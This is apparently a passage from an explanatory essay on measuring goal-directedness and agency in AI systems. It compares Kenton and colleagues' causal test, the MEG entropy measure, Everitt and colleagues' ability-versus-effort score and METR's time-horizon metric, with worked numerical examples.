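If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns of the change will start going left, which is evidence that it went right to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

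On this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired its heater to cool the room, it would carry on as before. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its process of creation is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reward (reinforcement learning) is generally not an agent once training has stopped, although the training process is. A bacterium might not be an agent either. If sugar became poisonous, an individual would presumably keep swimming towards it, and only its lineage would adapt.

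A language model is harder to classify. Its weights are fixed, so it looks like the frozen policy. But if we swap the effects of its "up" and "down" commands during a session, it may use the results to compensate. It may also adapt at once if the prompt describes the swap, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when someone informs them of a change. The classification depends on whether we treat the information as an input to a fixed decision rule or as a change to the rule, and the same question arises for a sentence spoken to a person. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is relative to the variables in the causal model.

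### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a measure with degrees. They turn Dennett's predictive test for goals into a number. For a given goal, they consider imaginary agents that pursue it with different levels of success and otherwise choose as randomly as possible. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* is the improvement in prediction that the best-fitting imaginary agent gives over random choice:

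MEG = max of average [ln p(action | goal) − ln p(action | random)]

Suppose that a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19 nats

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Doubling the value of the cheese does not change this score. A system that cannot affect the outcome scores zero.

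A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one makes a perfectly predictable choice between two options, so it too scores 0.69 nats. Kenton and colleagues' test does not count it as an agent. The results differ because MEG measures how well a goal predicts what the system does now, while Kenton and colleagues test what it would do if its actions had different effects.

MEG has some familiar weaknesses. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, just as the correcting and inverting controllers had identical scores. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative sign. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so a thousand easy choices can score higher than one difficult one.

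For language models, the result depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. With a flexible enough set of goals, any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, since we can always attribute to it the goal of doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. When the model uses tools, we could choose an outcome beyond the text, such as whether a program passes its tests. The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is practical in a test environment but not in a real company.

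### Ability and effort

A poor result on such tests may mean that a system was not pursuing the goal or that it was unable to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

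In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the instrument was noisy. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. A model that can measure almost perfectly but builds towers averaging 16 centimetres would score 0.5. A weaker model whose measuring errors limit it to 16 centimetres would score 1 if it reached that height. Their scores differ, although their towers are equally tall, because the score measures how fully a model uses the ability it has.

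Everitt and colleagues tested the component skills of a task separately to estimate what each model could achieve. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. They ran these tests in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the method still applies.

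The method assumes that a model can combine its separate skills. If combining them is a further skill, a model that lacks it will look unmotivated when it is less able. The method also requires a known goal, which Everitt and colleagues assign. It therefore measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it is given, and cannot detect a goal that nobody gave it.

The distinction between ability and effort also applies to the best-known measure of progress in AI agents, the "time horizon". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Like search efficiency, the score is most useful for comparing systems on the same tasks.

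A time horizon measures a model's competence by how long the tasks would take a person. It does not measure how far ahead the model planned or how long it ran. A simple program can do weeks of human work, such as adding a million numbers, without considering any alternatives. The evaluators also set the goal and judge the result, so the score does not depend on whether the model would pursue anything without instructions.

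Long tasks usually require a system to notice mistakes and try another approach, so a high score on METR's tasks is some evidence of flexible behaviour. To measure this directly, an evaluator would have to interfere during the task, for example by disabling a tool or changing what a command does, and compare the results with those of a fixed script. A low score is even weaker evidence about agency, because the tasks are mostly about software and a dog would fail nearly all of them.
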